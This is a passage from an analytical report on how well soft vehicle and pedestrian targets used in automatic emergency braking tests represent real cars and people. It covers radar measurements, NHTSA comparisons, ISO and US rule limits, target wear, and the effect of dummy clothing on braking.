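At the track, the developers tried various arrangements of reflective and absorbing material. The most successful arrangement closed off the body down to the platform with reflective material at the axle. They built this into the next version, which they took to a third workshop, hosted by NHTSA in the United States in July 2016. The visitors now accepted the target's appearance, but the internal reflections still interfered with identifying and locating it. The developers tried many more treatments, but none was satisfactory. Grover and colleagues attributed this to the limited materials and analysis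 equipment at the track.

Three large suppliers then offered to work directly with Dynamic Research. In August 2016, in Ohio and then in California, they changed how the reflective material sealed the front and rear bulkheads against the platform, and used absorbing material in the side skirts to shield the space between the axles. With less radar getting inside, the false echoes were no longer a problem. The suppliers also measured the target from all around. According to the patent, at least part of the roof still has to let radio waves through, because the platform finds its position by satellite.

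The final version appeared at a confirmation event in Sweden in November 2016. Dynamic Research supplied two copies, and the visitors drove towards and past them while the targets were stationary and while they were moving. Members of the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations then approved the target as an acceptable representation of a car for lidar, radar and cameras. The International Organization for Standardization based much of its specification for car targets on this design.

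The sources give different numbers of workshops. Grover and colleagues mention four in their abstract and three in their conclusions, although they describe four events and the suppliers' sessions in August. Snyder and colleagues count five public workshops and three radar tuning meetings between August 2015 and December 2016. The two papers may have grouped the meetings differently, but Snyder and colleagues also give a starting date a month later than the first workshop that Grover and colleagues describe. Both accounts say the developers let the industry measure the target, changed it, and let the industry measure it again.

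### Softness, fidelity and the platform

Features that make a soft target more like a car tend to make it harder or heavier. The Fiesta target needed stiffening blocks and ribs to hold its shape, and wheel blocks to look right. For a safe collision, these parts should have been as small and soft as possible, but Grover and colleagues say the final design favoured fidelity. The patent describes the same conflict for the wheels, which should match real ones in size although larger wheels are more likely to damage the test car.

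The all-round target also takes longer to reset than the SSV. Hook-and-loop fasteners hold its 39 foam pieces together, and at higher speeds the test car drives through it and scatters them. Snyder and colleagues found that five people could rebuild it in 6.1 to 7.7 minutes, and three people in 7.9 to 10.1 minutes. The crew may also have to reconnect the satellite antenna, check distances and drive the platform back to its starting point, so the interval after a collision was about 20 minutes. The SSV is less versatile, but it takes less than a minute to reset and allows a test about every five minutes, so testers can collect several times as many collisions in the same time.

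The platform under the target also differs from a real car, which has open space and a shadow in the same place. NHTSA's version is 2.8 m long, 1.5 m wide and 10 cm high, and weighs about 318 kg. It has to carry the target at up to 80 km/h and survive being driven over. A camera that picks up the platform might not classify the object above it as a car, and a radar might receive an echo from near the ground, where real cars return little.

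The designers left some free space under the front and rear of the target and hid the platform's sides behind a dark skirt that looks like a shadow. The skirt absorbs radar because much of the radar that passes under a real car keeps going and never returns to the sensor. For a car standing alone, absorbing the wave and letting it pass have nearly the same effect, so a test with a single target would not reveal the difference. The effects might differ with another vehicle on the far side, because a real gap could let some of that vehicle's echo through and the skirt would block it.

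### Should carmakers judge the target?

The companies that rated the target also make the systems it would be used to test. They were well qualified to rate it because they know which cues their software uses, and NHTSA does not. Snyder and colleagues could not examine the control algorithms of the cars they tested because the algorithms are proprietary. Finding and removing the internal reflections required the industry's sensors and the suppliers' engineers.

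But the companies also had an interest in the result. A maker whose good system fails because of a fault in the target loses points and has every reason to complain, whereas no one involved loses by keeping quiet about a fault that lets a weak system pass. Industry approval is therefore better evidence that the target is not unfairly hard than that it is not too easy.

However, the companies did not push only for an easy target. ADAC's joint tests with manufacturers had shown that the sled reflected too much, which could have helped a radar detect the balloon. In 2015 the companies wanted the GVT's platform to add less to the radar echo. They also compete with one another and use different sensors, so a fault in the target that helps one firm may not help its rivals.

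Outsiders can check little of the judgement, which is harder to defend. The companies gave subjective ratings in three broad categories, based on their own measurements. The published account of the approval gives no measurements and no limit that the target had to meet, and one of its three authors worked for Dynamic Research. A better safeguard than excluding the industry is to have someone with no braking system to sell measure the target too, and NHTSA commissioned Michigan Tech to do this. Excluding the industry would have left the reflection fault in place.

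### Four real cars on a turntable

*Evaluation of 3D Surrogate Vehicles for Automotive Safety Tests*, by Buller, Lundin and colleagues, reports radar measurements of the foam target and four real cars: a 2016 Ford Fiesta, a 2013 Subaru Impreza, a 2008 Hyundai Accent and a 2004 Toyota Camry. The researchers put each one on a turntable and measured its echoes through a full circle. The radar stood 55 m away and worked at 28 and 94 GHz, on either side of the usual 77 GHz.

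For each object they worked out F(s), the share of readings weaker than a strength s. If a radar needs an echo of at least s to detect an object, F(s) is also the share of readings in which it misses the object. They compared two objects by the largest vertical distance between their curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

D is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if the readings do not overlap. From behind, at 28 GHz, D was between 0.059 and 0.116 for the six pairs of real cars. For the target, it was 0.148 against the Subaru, 0.196 against the Fiesta, 0.228 against the Toyota and 0.242 against the Hyundai. The target therefore differed more from each car than any two cars differed from each other. Even between the target and the Fiesta, which it copies, the miss rates were almost 20 percentage points apart at the threshold where they differed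 most.

In general, the target was easier to detect than the real cars, especially from the front. Its strongest echoes were no stronger than the cars', but it returned fewer weak ones, and its echo dropped less at oblique angles. Buller and colleagues conclude that tests with the target would give "optimistic performance results". They also say that a radar designed to detect vehicles should perform well against it. The two statements are compatible, because the second means only that a working system can pass the test, not that a system that passes will detect real cars equally well.

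The companies reported a fault that made the target harder to handle, and the difference that remained made it easier to detect. This fits the worry about the industry's stake, but it does not show that anyone withheld information, because the companies may not have measured the same thing.

It is also unclear how much the difference matters for braking. A radar takes many readings during an approach, and not all of them have to exceed the threshold. But the viewing angle hardly changes in a straight approach, so a car that reflects weakly at that angle may reflect weakly throughout. The researchers did not set a limit for an acceptable D or calculate the uncertainty of their values, and they tested only four cars, all small or medium-sized. The main part of the radar beam was only 1.5 m wide at the turntable, so from the side it covered less than half of a car's length.

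These curves show how strong the echoes are but not where they come from, which was the problem in 2016. According to Snyder and colleagues, Michigan Tech's tests for NHTSA also included range profiles, which record the distance of each echo. Michigan Tech found that the GVT's reflections were in reasonable positions and that rebuilding the target caused little variation. The HiFi team, by contrast, found a large mismatch between soft targets and real cars. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the HiFi team looked at several targets and neither project had an agreed limit for how different a target may be.

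### The GVT and the SSV on the track

NHTSA also compared the GVT with the SSV by testing how cars responded to them. Between July 2016 and May 2017, Snyder and colleagues drove a 2017 Volvo S90, a 2015 Mercedes C300 and a 2015 Tesla Model S towards the back of each target. The target stood still, moved more slowly than the test car, or braked in front of it. They varied the speeds to make nine conditions in total, and planned for each car to complete three runs per condition with each target.

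They recorded the time to collision when the car warned its driver and when it began to brake. For a target that stands still or moves at a constant speed, time to collision is the distance to the target divided by the closing speed. At 40 km/h, a car 11 m from a stationary target has a time to collision of about one second. A higher value means the car reacted earlier.

The Tesla ran one version of its firmware in the SSV tests and a newer one in the GVT tests. On average it warned 0.084 seconds earlier for the GVT and braked 0.067 seconds later, but either the target or the firmware could have caused these differences. NHTSA was right to set the data aside, which left two cars in the comparison. Repeating a few SSV runs with the new firmware would have shown how much of the difference the firmware caused.

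The researchers analysed the results in three ways. They first checked whether the range of three values for one target overlapped the range for the other. For the Volvo and the Mercedes together, the ranges overlapped in 13 of 18 comparisons for warnings and 14 of 18 for braking. This is a poor measure of agreement, because scattered readings overlap more easily than consistent ones. When the Mercedes approached a slower target at 40 km/h, it began braking between 0.450 and 0.928 seconds before collision with the SSV. The GVT's whole range fell inside that interval, so the comparison counted as an overlap, even though the middle values were 0.299 seconds apart.

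They also compared the median of the three values. This table gives the difference in the onset of braking, GVT minus SSV, so a positive number means the car braked earlier for the GVT.

| Condition | Volvo S90 (seconds) | Mercedes C300 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h, target stopped | +0.040 | +0.029 |
| 32 km/h, target stopped | +0.010 | +0.079 |
| 40 km/h, target stopped | +0.002 | +0.055 |
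| 40 km/h, target at 16 km/h | +0.027 | −0.299 |
| 56 km/h, target at 16 km/h | +0.033 | +0.018 |
| 56 km/h, target at 32 km/h | +0.015 | +0.030 |
| 72 km/h, target at 32 km/h | −0.035 | +0.005 |
| Both at 40 km/h, target brakes | +0.103 | +0.082 |
| Both at 56 km/h, target brakes | +0.089 | +0.092 |

The cars braked earlier for the GVT in 16 of the 18 comparisons. If the targets made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 760. The warnings showed no such pattern, coming earlier for the GVT in 10 of the 18 comparisons.

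The comparisons are not fully independent, since they all come from two cars. The GVT runs also could not start until the design was final in late 2016, so the SSV runs may have taken place months earlier in different conditions. But the pattern is too regular to dismiss, and it agrees with Michigan Tech's finding that the GVT is easier to detect than a real car.

The typical difference in timing was about 0.03 seconds. Snyder and colleagues conclude that any difference between the targets was too small to affect the test outcomes appreciably for these two cars. That is plausible for a car that stops with room to spare, but 0.03 seconds could decide the result for a car that only just stops. A car at 40 km/h travels a third of a metre in that time. If it needed the whole distance to stop at 9 m/s², braking 0.03 seconds later would make it hit the target at about 9 km/h. The report did not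 compare how often the cars hit each target or how much speed they lost, so its conclusion about outcomes is an inference from timing.

### Does "no difference found" mean "equivalent"?

The third analysis was a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m_GVT − m_SSV) / √(s²_GVT/3 + s²_SSV/3)

Here m is the average of the three runs with a target and s is their standard deviation. A large t means the difference is large compared with the scatter. The difference was significant at the 5% level in only five comparisons. Three involved the Tesla, and the other two were the Mercedes's warning and braking at 32 km/h towards a stopped target. The Volvo and the Mercedes together therefore had two significant differences in 36 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce if the targets were identical.

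This result is also what one would expect if the targets differed slightly, because three runs per target are too few to detect a small difference. The researchers used two degrees of freedom, a setting that depends on the number of runs, so t had to exceed 4.30 for a difference to be statistically significant. If the runs with each target have a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds, the averages must be about 0.105 seconds apart to reach that threshold, which is more than three times the typical difference in the table. The usual formula for this version of the test gives between two and four degrees of freedom, so the researchers chose the value that makes a difference hardest to detect. NHTSA's standard procedure calls for seven runs per condition, which would have lowered the required difference to about 0.04 seconds.

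For example, when the Volvo approached a stopped target at 24 km/h, it began to brake between 0.651 and 0.721 seconds before collision with the SSV, and between 0.734 and 0.780 seconds before collision with the GVT. It braked earlier in every GVT run than in any SSV run, yet the difference was not statistically significant in a t-test. The t-test result is reasonable because, even if the targets were identical, the two sets of three runs would not overlap one time in ten, so a single condition can prove little. The researchers acknowledge that three runs may not be representative and that they could not check whether the data followed a normal distribution, as the test assumes.

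To show that two targets are equivalent, testers must first decide how large a difference they would tolerate, for example 0.05 seconds, and then collect enough runs to show that the true difference is very probably smaller. NHTSA did not set such a limit in this study. Its data support the claim that the two targets produced similar timing in two cars, but not the claim that the targets are interchangeable.

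Even proof of equivalence would leave out the real car. Let f(x) be the time to collision at which a car starts to brake. Each target has its own validity gap, and subtracting one from the other gives

(E_GVT[f] − E_real[f]) − (E_SSV[f] − E_real[f]) = E_GVT[f] − E_SSV[f]

Comparing the two targets with each other can't reveal an error that both share. If a system braked 1.0 seconds before collision for both targets but 0.9 seconds before for real cars, the comparison would show perfect agreement, even though each target made the system look 0.1 seconds better than it is. Such a shared error is quite possible, because both targets imitate a Ford Fiesta and Michigan Tech assessed the radar echo of both. NHTSA used the SSV as its benchmark, so the comparison can be no better than the evidence that cars respond to the SSV as they do to real cars. That evidence is mainly radar scans and a close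 visual resemblance.

Testers could fill part of this gap without hitting a real car by comparing the timing of warnings for real cars and targets, much as ADAC and its partners compared the V60's responses to a balloon and a Touran. The Volvo and the Mercedes warned their drivers between 1.4 and 2.9 seconds before collision, which may leave a steering robot enough time to turn away from a real parked car. Comparing braking, where the GVT and the SSV seemed to differ, would be far riskier because it began only 0.45 to 1.5 seconds before collision.

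## What does standardising a test target settle, and what does it leave out?

In November 2016, the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations accepted the Global Vehicle Target (GVT), which was one firm's product. That decision gave rival manufacturers no specification to build to and laboratories no way to check whether their own copies still matched the original. A written standard can provide both by listing the properties a target must have for each kind of sensor, setting a limit for each property and describing how to measure it. Anyone can then build a target from any materials, as long as it meets the limits.

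The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its target standards as the ISO 19206 series. Part 1 (ISO, 2018) covers targets that represent only the rear of a passenger car. Part 2 (2018) covers pedestrian targets, and part 4 (2020) covers cyclist targets. Part 3 (ISO, 2021) specifies a car target that sensors should recognise from every direction, and the accuracy of the platform that moves it. Part 7, on the systems that carry targets, was still a draft when NHTSA issued its braking rule in 2024.

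Euro NCAP's *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (TB 025, 2018) is closer to a description of one product. It specifies a white hatchback 4,023 mm long and 1,712 mm wide without its mirrors, with a tolerance of 50 mm on each. It also sets limits on how much near-infrared light (850 to 910 nm) each surface reflects. The tyres must reflect 10 to 40% of this light, the black part of the rear bumper less than 10%, and the white vinyl more than 70%.

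The side windows and the lighter part of the rear window also have to reflect more than 70%. That is reasonable for printed vinyl, but ordinary window glass reflects less than a tenth of the light that hits it squarely. A lidar could therefore get a strong echo from the target's window and a weak one from a real car's. The limit is still useful for comparing results, because copies of the GVT that meet it match each other.

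Common measurement methods also save work. Early developers of targets used either sophisticated radar facilities or ad hoc measurements with car-grade equipment, according to *Development of a Procedure to Correlate, Validate and Confirm Radar Characteristics* (2020). Results from such different methods are hard to compare, so SAE International's *Test Target Correlation* (2020) sets out one procedure for measuring real objects, a second for scoring how well a target correlates with them, and a third for finding unacceptable changes once the target is in use. Unlike a simple pass, a score shows which of two acceptable targets is closer to the real object.

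### From the echoes of real cars to a limit

ISO's limit on radar cross section (RCS) comes from measurements of real cars. Part 3 documents tests of several vehicles with two radars, and NHTSA reports that the vehicles' RCS varied by up to 10 dB in either direction. ISO allows the target's RCS to vary by the same amount.

To check a target, a laboratory first aims its radar at two metal corner reflectors of known RCS and works out a correction. A robotic cart then carries the radar slowly towards the back of the target, from 100 m away to 5 m. The cart makes this run with the radar at 23, 48 and 90 cm above the ground, to even out the effect of reflections from the road. Software smooths the readings from each height with a sliding window 5 m wide and averages the three sets into one curve. Under the US rule, at least 92% of the points on the curve must lie within the band.

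The other 8% could all fall in one stretch of the approach. On a 95 m approach, that stretch would be 7.6 m long, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about half a second. If the system decides whether to brake in that stretch, a target that passes the radar check could still mislead it.

A separate limit requires between 86 and 95% of the reflected power to come from a defined region of the target. This is useful because the 2016 version of the GVT could have met a limit on total strength despite its false echoes.

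Euro NCAP's bulletin takes a different approach to strength. It gives the permitted RCS at distance R, in dBsm, as

RCS = 16 − k · min(R − R₀, 0)² ± 6

The values of k and R₀ depend on the radar. For the Bosch model in the bulletin, k is 0.004 and R₀ is 48 m. Beyond 48 m the squared term is zero, so the RCS may lie between 10 and 22 dBsm, or about 10 to 158 m². Closer in, the beam no longer covers the whole car and the reading should fall. At 10 m the middle of the band is 16 − 0.004 × 38², or 10.2 dBsm. For the bulletin's Continental radar, k is 0.015 and R₀ is 34 m, so the middle of the band at 10 m is 7.4 dBsm. The limit therefore describes a target as measured by a particular radar, and a laboratory using another model may have to adjust the limit.

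The laboratory drives the radar towards the target three times and fits a curve of this form to the readings by least squares. The fitted curve must stay inside the band. Euro NCAP says it doesn't compare the raw readings with the limits because at some distances the waves cancel and the reading drops sharply. A lower limit that allowed for these drops would also admit a target whose average echo was too weak.

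Both bands are wide. By the radar equation, a radar can detect a target at the top of Euro NCAP's band from twice as far away as one at the bottom, and from 3.2 times as far for ISO's band. Staying within the band also doesn't rule out the difference Buller and colleagues found, in which the foam car was generally easier for a radar to detect than four real cars.

When ZF and the Automotive Safety Council objected that 10 dB was a large tolerance, NHTSA replied that real cars vary by that much. This shows that a target inside the tolerance band resembles some real car. But a laboratory usually tests with only one target, so the test doesn't cover the variety of real cars. Testers would need several targets spread across the band to represent that variety, or one target and a much narrower band to represent a typical car.

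### The test devices in US law

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, defines a "vehicle test device" as a device that simulates a passenger vehicle for testing AEB. It doesn't name a product, and it takes most of its limits from ISO's part 3. The back of the device must show a car's outline, a rear window, a high-mounted stop lamp, two tail lamps, two reflectors, a licence plate and two tyres. The rule sets ranges for the colours and near-infrared reflectance, and requires road-grade reflective sheeting on the reflectors and part of the tail lamps.

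NHTSA specified only the rear view of the test device that stands in for a car. Four commenters wanted limits for the sides too, and Bosch argued that the sides matter whenever a sensor can see them. NHTSA answered that no test in the rule depends on the sides. That is true when the tested car drives straight toward the back of a device, but less certain in the two tests where it drives past devices, either between two of them or alongside a pair that hides a child.

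AAA and the sensor maker Adasky questioned the choice of a small car because larger crossovers, SUVs and light trucks have become so popular in the United States. NHTSA kept the ISO dimensions and said it had no information to support a change. This puts the burden of proof on the critics, although NHTSA was better placed to run the comparison.

The carmaker FCA pointed out that NHTSA's research on the hidden-child test used a Honda Accord and a Toyota Highlander to hide the child, while the rule would use test devices. NHTSA then ran the test with real vehicles and with devices from two makers, and found "no appreciable differences in performance". This compares the devices with real vehicles directly, but only as obstructions, so it doesn't show whether a car brakes for a device in its path as it would for an Accord.

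NHTSA asked whether it should also test with real vehicles. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety suggested choosing them from the most frequently registered models. Carmakers and suppliers mostly opposed the idea because of the cost, the danger to test crews and the difficulty of repeating a test after a collision. ZF and the suppliers' association MEMA proposed a compromise in which manufacturers would document how their results with the soft target carry over to real cars.

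NHTSA rejected both the list and the documents. It wrote that the GVT is "representative of a genuine vehicle", but it cited as evidence its own 2015 statement about sensor scans of the SSV, the older rigid target. That statement has some relevance, because the two targets produced similar timing in NHTSA's track tests. Still, the documents would have shed light on the validity gap with little extra work, because carmakers already record how their sensors respond to real traffic.

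For pedestrians, the rule specifies an adult dummy the size of an average man and a dummy representing a child aged six to seven. Most of the limits come from ISO's part 2. That part doesn't specify skin colour, so NHTSA borrowed a range from the cyclist standard, from very dark to very light. NHTSA also took the radar measuring procedure from part 3, after its own tests showed that measuring at three heights gave more accurate values.

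Several commenters asked for a dummy representing a small woman, and others for dummies with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. NHTSA replied that it knew of no standard for a small female dummy and that dummies with mobility aids needed more research and development. It gave a similar answer about body heat. Relying on existing standards makes a legal test easier to defend, but it leaves out road users for whom nobody has written a standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that the evidence did not show that current systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy, which is some reassurance about women but not about people in wheelchairs.

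In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the rule's warning requirements and corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test. In January 2025 it delayed the amendments' effective date. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) describe how litigation and a regulatory freeze left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA announced a plan to move the compliance date for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Despite the press release's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, this is a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its publication to comment. In early December 2026 the date in force was still 1 September 2029. NHTSA said it wanted the delay because 2025 models had trouble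 consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement mentions changes to speed tolerances and malfunction checks, but none to the test devices.

### After fifty collisions

A target that met the limits when new may not meet them after repeated collisions. Zeits tested this for NHTSA with two targets, the Soft Car 360 from Dynamic Research and AB Dynamics, and the 4activeC2 from 4activeSystems. A car hit each one 50 times at 20 km/h. At eight points during the series, the team measured the target with two radars from directly behind and from 30 degrees to either side.

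In all 48 measurements of the Soft Car, every reading was within the ISO band. For the 4activeC2, four of the 48 measurements had less than the required 92% of readings within the band. Two of those four were taken from directly behind, the only direction the US rule covers. After 10 impacts, all of the Bosch radar's readings were within the band, but only 85.3% of the Continental radar's were. After 40 impacts, all of the Continental's readings were within the band, but only 80.1% of the Bosch's were. At both points, laboratories using different radars would have disagreed about whether to approve the target.

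Wear is probably not the main cause. After the low reading at 10 impacts, every measurement at 15, 20 and 25 impacts was fully inside the band, and worn material doesn't recover. The team had also taken both targets apart and rebuilt them before any impacts, and after one rebuild the 4activeC2's readings from one side fell to 83.2% and 85.1%. Small differences in how the crew assembled or positioned the target would explain both results better than wear. The impacts were also gentle. A collision at 50 km/h, which Zeits uses to illustrate how targets wear, has more than six times the energy of one at 20 km/h.

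Pedestrian dummies seem to vary more. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured a new adult dummy and a new child dummy in ten sessions, taking them apart and reassembling them each time. Under ISO's part 2, a laboratory derives the limits from measurements of real people, separately for each radar model. The only example in the standard, which the researchers used for reference, is a graph for an unnamed radar. The standard doesn't specify what share of the readings must fall within the limits.

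When the adult dummy faced the Bosch radar, the share of readings inside the example band ranged from 7 to 100% with the radar at a single height. With three heights, nine of the ten sessions reached 100% and the other reached only 35%. From the side, the view that matches a person crossing the road in front of a car, the adult dummy stayed inside the band in every session. The child dummy did worse. If the 92% threshold for cars applied to the three-height results, the child dummy would have failed 23 of its 80 measurements, compared with 7 of 80 for the adult.

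Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummies, because readings from the metal corner reflectors hardly changed between sessions. This rules out a drifting radar but not a small error in aiming, since turning a corner reflector by a few degrees barely changes its echo but might change the echo from a dummy's flat chest. Whether the variation comes from the dummy or from aiming matters little to a tester, because a crew that reassembles a dummy between runs also has to reposition it.

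If a target's echo changes during a test programme, cars tested in March and June face effectively different targets. Euro NCAP therefore has the laboratory verify the target at the start of each test series. NHTSA considered adding ISO's field check to its rule but decided against it, noting that used targets from "at least one company" had stayed within the limits and that the check doesn't cover every requirement. The results for the other company's target are a good argument for including the check. Even an incomplete check can catch a badly assembled target before it affects whether a car passes.

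The target is also deliberately revised. Euro NCAP's 2018 bulletin describes a kit that gives revision E, an older version of the GVT, radar properties similar to those of the newest version. Zeits was already testing revision G. Anyone comparing scores from different years needs to know which revision the laboratory used and whether it had fitted the kit.

### Sensors the standard did not foresee

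ISO limits part 3 to sensing technologies in common use in 2021 and says it anticipates future ones "where possible". This is reasonable, since nobody can specify a cue that no system yet uses. But carmakers can replace sensors and software faster than a committee can revise a standard, so a target may meet every requirement and still lack a cue that a car's system uses, as the first motorcyclist target lacked turning wheels.

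The infrared limits could have the same problem. Euro NCAP's bulletin covers wavelengths from 850 to 910 nm, and the US rule covers 850 to 950 nm. Some car lidars work at about 1,550 nm, where neither document specifies how much the target should reflect. Vinyl that reflects the right amount within the covered ranges may reflect quite a different amount at 1,550 nm.

The radar limits are also specific to the equipment. An old radar that mainly measures the strength and distance of an echo makes little use of the object's shape. A newer one that can separate echoes by height might detect that the foam car has no engine or that there is a platform under it. The target would still pass the check, because the check doesn't measure those properties. A standards committee can reduce this risk by regularly asking suppliers which cues their new software uses, and by comparing the target with real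 cars whenever a new kind of sensor comes into use.

### One target or several?

A single target makes results comparable. If two cars brake for the same foam hatchback at the same speed, a difference between their scores comes from the cars, not the targets. Carmakers that sell in Europe and the United States can also develop and test with one device, and regulators can share the cost of validating it. Before the GVT, Euro NCAP and NHTSA used different rear-end targets, so a manufacturer had to prepare for both.

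The cost is that ISO's target represents only small passenger cars, of the B and C market segments. Suppose that a system stops for 98% of hatchbacks, 90% of saloons and 80% of pick-ups, and that these make up 20, 30 and 50% of the vehicles it approaches. It then stops for

0.2 × 98 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 86.6%

of real vehicles. A test with a perfect copy of a hatchback would give 98%. The validity gap is more than 11 percentage points, and no improvement in the foam, the paint or the radar reflectors would reduce it.

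A small car can still be a reasonable choice because it has a smaller outline than a van and often reflects less radar. If a system can detect the small car, larger vehicles may be easier for it to detect. This argument works better for detection than for classification. A pick-up has a high tailgate, often with open space below it, and a van has a tall, flat back. Software trained to recognise cars from behind could classify either with less confidence, even though both are bigger than a Fiesta.

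Grover and colleagues conceded that a variety of targets might have made systems more robust than a single one. They gave no measurements, but the idea is plausible, because a trick that works only for one printed skin or one arrangement of reflectors would fail on the others.

Using several targets would create other problems. Each one needs a platform, spare parts and validation against real vehicles, and a poor imitation of a pick-up could mislead testers more than having no pick-up target. Running every test with three targets would also triple the number of runs. If laboratories could choose among the targets, some manufacturers might look for a laboratory that used the easiest one.

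NHTSA already avoids most of this problem in another part of the test. FMVSS No. 127 lets NHTSA test on a road with no lane markings, one line or two, in any colour. Bosch and the robotaxi company Zoox asked for more specific markings, but NHTSA refused because real roads vary and it wanted manufacturers to design for all of them. US regulations define "any" in such a standard to mean that the agency may choose which value to test, so manufacturers have to be ready for every one.

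The same reasoning applies to the vehicle in the road. NHTSA could specify a small car, a pick-up and a van as targets. It could use the small car for results meant for comparison and reserve the right to substitute either of the others. Somebody would first have to build and validate the pick-up and van targets. After that, NHTSA would need few extra test runs, because manufacturers could not know in advance which target their car would face.

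## Do cars that brake for the standard dummy brake for one dressed differently?

A test crew can change a dummy's clothes in minutes, whereas a foam pick-up takes years to build and validate. IIHS normally dresses its pedestrian dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how cars respond to dummies in other outfits.

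### Four outfits in the dark

A 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy started from the near side of the road in some runs and from the far side in others. Kidd and Spivey used four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the black trousers with a retroreflective running jacket
- the black outfit with retroreflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints
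- a white sweatshirt and trousers

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright from behind the headlights. Strips on the joints help human drivers because people quickly recognise the way a walking person's limbs move.

The researchers tested each outfit with low beams at three levels of street lighting at the crossing: none, 10 lux and the federally recommended 20 lux. They also tested the black outfit with high beams and no street lighting. They did up to three runs per condition, stopping early if the car clearly failed or succeeded.

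In 167 runs, the cars hit the dummy 59% of the time. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%, which was a single run. (One line of the preprint calls the Mazda a CX-9.) IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average share of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy, where 100% means it stopped in time:

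| Car and street lighting | Black | Jacket | Strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |
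| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | not tested |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

At 10 lux, the Honda's braking was nearly faultless for white clothes but useless for the reflective jacket, so a test with only one of these outfits would have been misleading. The Mazda also did not respond to the reflective strips. It slowed more for the jacket than for black clothing in the dark, but more for black clothing at 20 lux. No outfit was the easiest for every car at every light level.

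Each percentage averages only about four runs, so one failed run can change it by 25 points. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing as the light increased may therefore be due to chance. The zeros are firmer evidence because they recurred across conditions. The Honda did not slow for reflective clothing in any of 12 conditions (two outfits, three light levels and two crossing directions), and the Mazda did not slow for the strips in any of six.

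Half of the low-beam conditions used reflective clothing, so the overall collision rates are not estimates for real roads. IIHS also says that the Subaru slowed by more than 80% in its one collision, which doesn't match the preprint. If the other 52 runs ended in a full stop, an average speed reduction of 98% means the car slowed by at most about a fifth in the run with the collision. The 82% in the table is an average over several runs, and IIHS seems to have mistaken it for the result of a single run.

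In IIHS's earlier night ratings, which used the standard outfit, the Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5. Kidd and Spivey did not test the standard outfit themselves, so differences in lighting or procedure could explain part of the contrast between the CR-V's rating and its failures in their tests.

### Narrow design or a broken outline?

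Kidd and Spivey suggest that the standard requirements for dummies "may encourage narrow design" of braking software, which would then work less well on real roads. If so, the software would be fitted too closely to the dummy.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment only weakly supports it. A system fitted to the usual dummy should do best with the outfit most like the usual one, which here was all black. The Mazda did best with black at 20 lux, but in the dark it did better with the jacket and with white clothing. The Honda did best with white. Subaru's engineers had the same standard dummies, and their car stopped for nearly everything, so using these dummies may allow a design that works well only for similar clothing, but doesn't force it. Kidd and Spivey also had no information on how any of the companies trained or tuned its software.

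Their other explanation is that strips on black clothing break up the human outline, so the camera records separate bright pieces instead of a body. They cite a 2023 Transport Canada study by Charlebois and colleagues to support the idea that clothing can distort the shape a system is designed to detect. The Honda's results fit this explanation well, because the car slowed only for a dummy dressed in one colour from neck to ankle, and a bright jacket over black trousers splits the figure at the waist. The Mazda's results fit if its software can recognise a person from a bright torso but not from scattered strips.

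Alternatively, the reflected headlights might overexpose the camera image, or the software might ignore bright reflections at night because road signs and marker posts produce them too, and braking for every sign would be dangerous. Radar should have been less sensitive to the clothes than a camera. Two of the three cars had both radar and cameras, so at least one of the two that ignored the strips had radar. That car's software may have needed the camera to confirm what the radar detected.

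If a broken outline, overexposure or a filter for bright reflections made a car fail to brake for the dummy, the car would also fail to brake for a real person in the same clothes. The dummy would then be a good stand-in, and the test's flaw would be using only one outfit. If the software had instead learned some peculiarity of the dummy, the car might respond differently to real people even in ordinary clothes.

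Testers could find out whether the clothing or the dummy is the cause by comparing a dummy and a real person, each in standard and in reflective clothing. For safety, the person could walk past a parked car while the testers record whether its software reports a pedestrian. If the system recognises both in standard clothes and neither in reflective strips, the clothing is the cause. If it recognises the person in strips but not the dummy, the dummy is the cause. Kidd and Spivey tested only the dummy, so their results show that two of the systems are sensitive to clothing, but not whether those systems would respond the same way to a person.

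### Work clothes by day and night

Road workers' reflective strips are usually on bright orange or yellow fabric, not on black. Kidd and Spivey left open whether bright fabric would preserve the outline. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) helps answer this. AAA tested four cars with an adult dummy dressed in two ways: in its standard, non-reflective clothing, and in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, the class of clothing that US road workers wear.

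The cars approached at 40 km/h while the dummy crossed at 5 km/h. At night, the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. Each car did five runs per condition. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy.

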